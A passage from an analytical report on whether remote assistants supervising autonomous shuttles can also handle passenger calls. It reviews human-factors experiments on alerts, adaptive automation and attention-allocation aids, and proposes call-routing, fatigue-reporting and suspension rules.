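The instructions may explain much of this, because Bogg and Birrell told participants that amber meant the car had stopped but would probably move again. They also removed the border only during one car's last stop in each trial, so some of the difference could come from timing.

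Bogg and Birrell suggest that the display should confirm when a car is behaving as expected and show no message when the car's software is uncertain. That could work for someone who watches the screen continuously, but an assistant on the phone could easily overlook a missing message. A distinct alarm for an unexplained stop would probably suit the shuttle assistant better. The operator should count missed stops as well as needless interventions, because one can rise as the other falls.

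Adaptive automation takes over part of the work when a person seems to need help. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested it with 16 young adults on five-minute simulated missions. Participants identified targets seen by a drone, helped a ground robot past obstacles, answered radio messages and pressed a key whenever a symbol on a map moved. In some missions, software took over identifying targets halfway through. In others, it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four movements on the map. The table shows results for the second half of the missions, except workload, which participants rated at the end.

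| | No automation | Automation for everyone | Automation only if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The experiment gives good evidence that people monitor better when software takes over one of their tasks. The evidence for adapting the help to the individual is weaker, because nearly everyone needed it. In 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, the software took over halfway through, just as it did when everyone got the help. People therefore had almost the same help in both arrangements, so it is hard to see why adaptation itself would have made them notice so many more changes.

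In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, people noticed 35% of map changes while identifying targets, but only 13% when the change came as the ground robot stopped and its status bar flashed. A flashing notice for each passenger call could similarly cause supervisors to miss a change on the shuttle display.

### Telling assistants where to look

Software could also choose which shuttle the assistant should attend to next. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* with 12 people, who each directed eight simulated robots collecting objects from a building. A computer model calculated which robot most needed attention. People chose robots freely in one eight-minute mission, saw the model's choices highlighted in another, and had to attend to the robot the software chose in a third.

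The three arrangements produced no statistically reliable difference in score, although the model had predicted that people would score nearly three points more if they followed its choices. People felt less workload when the software chose for them, but each interaction took about 1.6 seconds longer than when they chose for themselves. Crandall and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the time people needed to understand what was happening with a robot they hadn't picked. Of the 12 people, eight liked the arrangement in which the software chose least, and eight preferred the highlighted suggestions.

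With only 12 people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But it shows that a good order is not enough if following it slows down each job. For the shuttles, the operator should probably highlight the most urgent request and let the assistant decide, especially since a passenger may have just mentioned information the software doesn't have.

Vibration could reach an assistant who is already using their eyes and ears. Wang and colleagues gave 18 people a vest with 40 small motors, which vibrated to show where other vehicles were approaching from. The participants monitored a simulated car or drone with screens alone, the vest alone or both. With the car, they rated their own situation awareness at an average of 21.3 with screens alone, 23.7 with the vest alone and 25.5 with both. With the drone, the average was 16.0 with screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, whether or not they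 also had screens.

The vest did not reliably change workload, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest increase. The ratings measured how aware people felt, not how many hazards they located correctly. Every trial was short and contained a hazard announced by a tone, so the results may not apply to a quiet 12-hour shift. Participants also did not have to hold a conversation. The simulator supplied every hazard's location, so the vest never missed one. On a real shuttle, the vest would give no warning of a hazard that the sensors failed to detect.

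### Dividing the work between people

The operator could instead give different jobs to different people. For example, some staff could watch for problems and pass them to colleagues who intervene. Colley and colleagues describe a proposal by Schrank and Kettwich for a control centre in which a coordinator keeps an overview of all incidents, some staff drive individual vehicles remotely and others manage a fleet.

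Waymo already divides some of the work between teams. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only the company's Event Response Team can move a stopped vehicle. That team works in the United States, while about half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). An agent who discovers a collision may therefore have to hand the case to a colleague in another country.

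Each handover takes time because the new person has to work out what is happening. Bogg and Birrell did not measure this time, since their participants passed cars to an imaginary colleague. The extra 1.6 seconds in the robot experiment is a rough guide, but it comes from one person moving between robots. Two people also have to brief each other, which occupies them both.

The number of handovers depends on where the operator divides the work. Suppose each briefing takes 20 seconds. If a watcher passed all 20 requests an hour to a colleague, each of them would spend almost seven minutes an hour on briefings. If the call centre took all the calls and passed on only the two requests an hour that concern a shuttle or someone's safety, briefings would take 40 seconds an hour. Separating calls from vehicles therefore requires much less briefing time here than separating watching from intervening.

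The operator would save little by moving the calls to the assistants. The calls for each group of ten shuttles take 20 minutes an hour, so one person in the call centre could serve two groups and be busy 67% of the time. Moving all the calls would therefore save at most half a post per group. The real saving would be smaller, because someone would still have to take the calls when an assistant is busy.

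### Approving, dropping and withdrawing the calls

The operator could reasonably approve the eight routine calls if the shuttles can stop safely anywhere on the route and the assistants pass the test. It should set the pass mark before the test, with limits for each assistant and for the group. Calls about a shuttle or someone's safety should still go to the call centre first. German operators would need an exception for contact after an emergency stop.

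The phone system should drop the calls automatically, because people often don't reduce their own workload when they should. In an earlier experiment that Crandall and colleagues describe, 16 people did worse with eight robots than with six. They could have left two robots unused, but only three people did so. The operator could set rules like these:

| What happens | Where calls go |
|---|---|
| A shuttle sends a request | The current call returns to the call centre, and no new ones reach the assistant until the request is resolved |
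| Two shuttles need help at once, or one has a collision | The call centre takes all calls until a supervisor ends the incident |
| The assistant reports being tired | The call centre takes all calls for the rest of the shift |

Staff may hesitate to report tiredness if they think it will count against them. Aurora has a policy against retaliation for such reports. May Mobility asks its staff before every shift whether they are well rested, and a manager assesses whether they are fit to work. The shuttle operator could use a similar check to decide whether an assistant should take calls that day.

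The operator should suspend the duty after a single serious failure that the calls may have contributed to, and investigate before restoring it. Waiting for statistical proof would be reckless, because the operator would have to let about seven failures happen in 300 urgent requests before it had clear evidence that the true failure rate was above 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, the operator would expect three failures and would see seven or more only about 3% of the time.

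An organisation should also test again when the work changes, even if the change seems minor. Crandall and colleagues found that a more sensitive mouse wheel cut the time people spent on a search task from 20 seconds to 15, which made their model's original predictions wrong. A new shuttle route could matter much more. If it raised requests from two to three per shuttle per hour, an assistant who answered only the routine calls would be busy 77% of the time.

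The operator can withdraw the duty only if someone else can take the calls. If it closes the call centre to save money, it will have nowhere to send calls when an assistant is overloaded, so it should keep enough staff there to take back all the calls on the same day.
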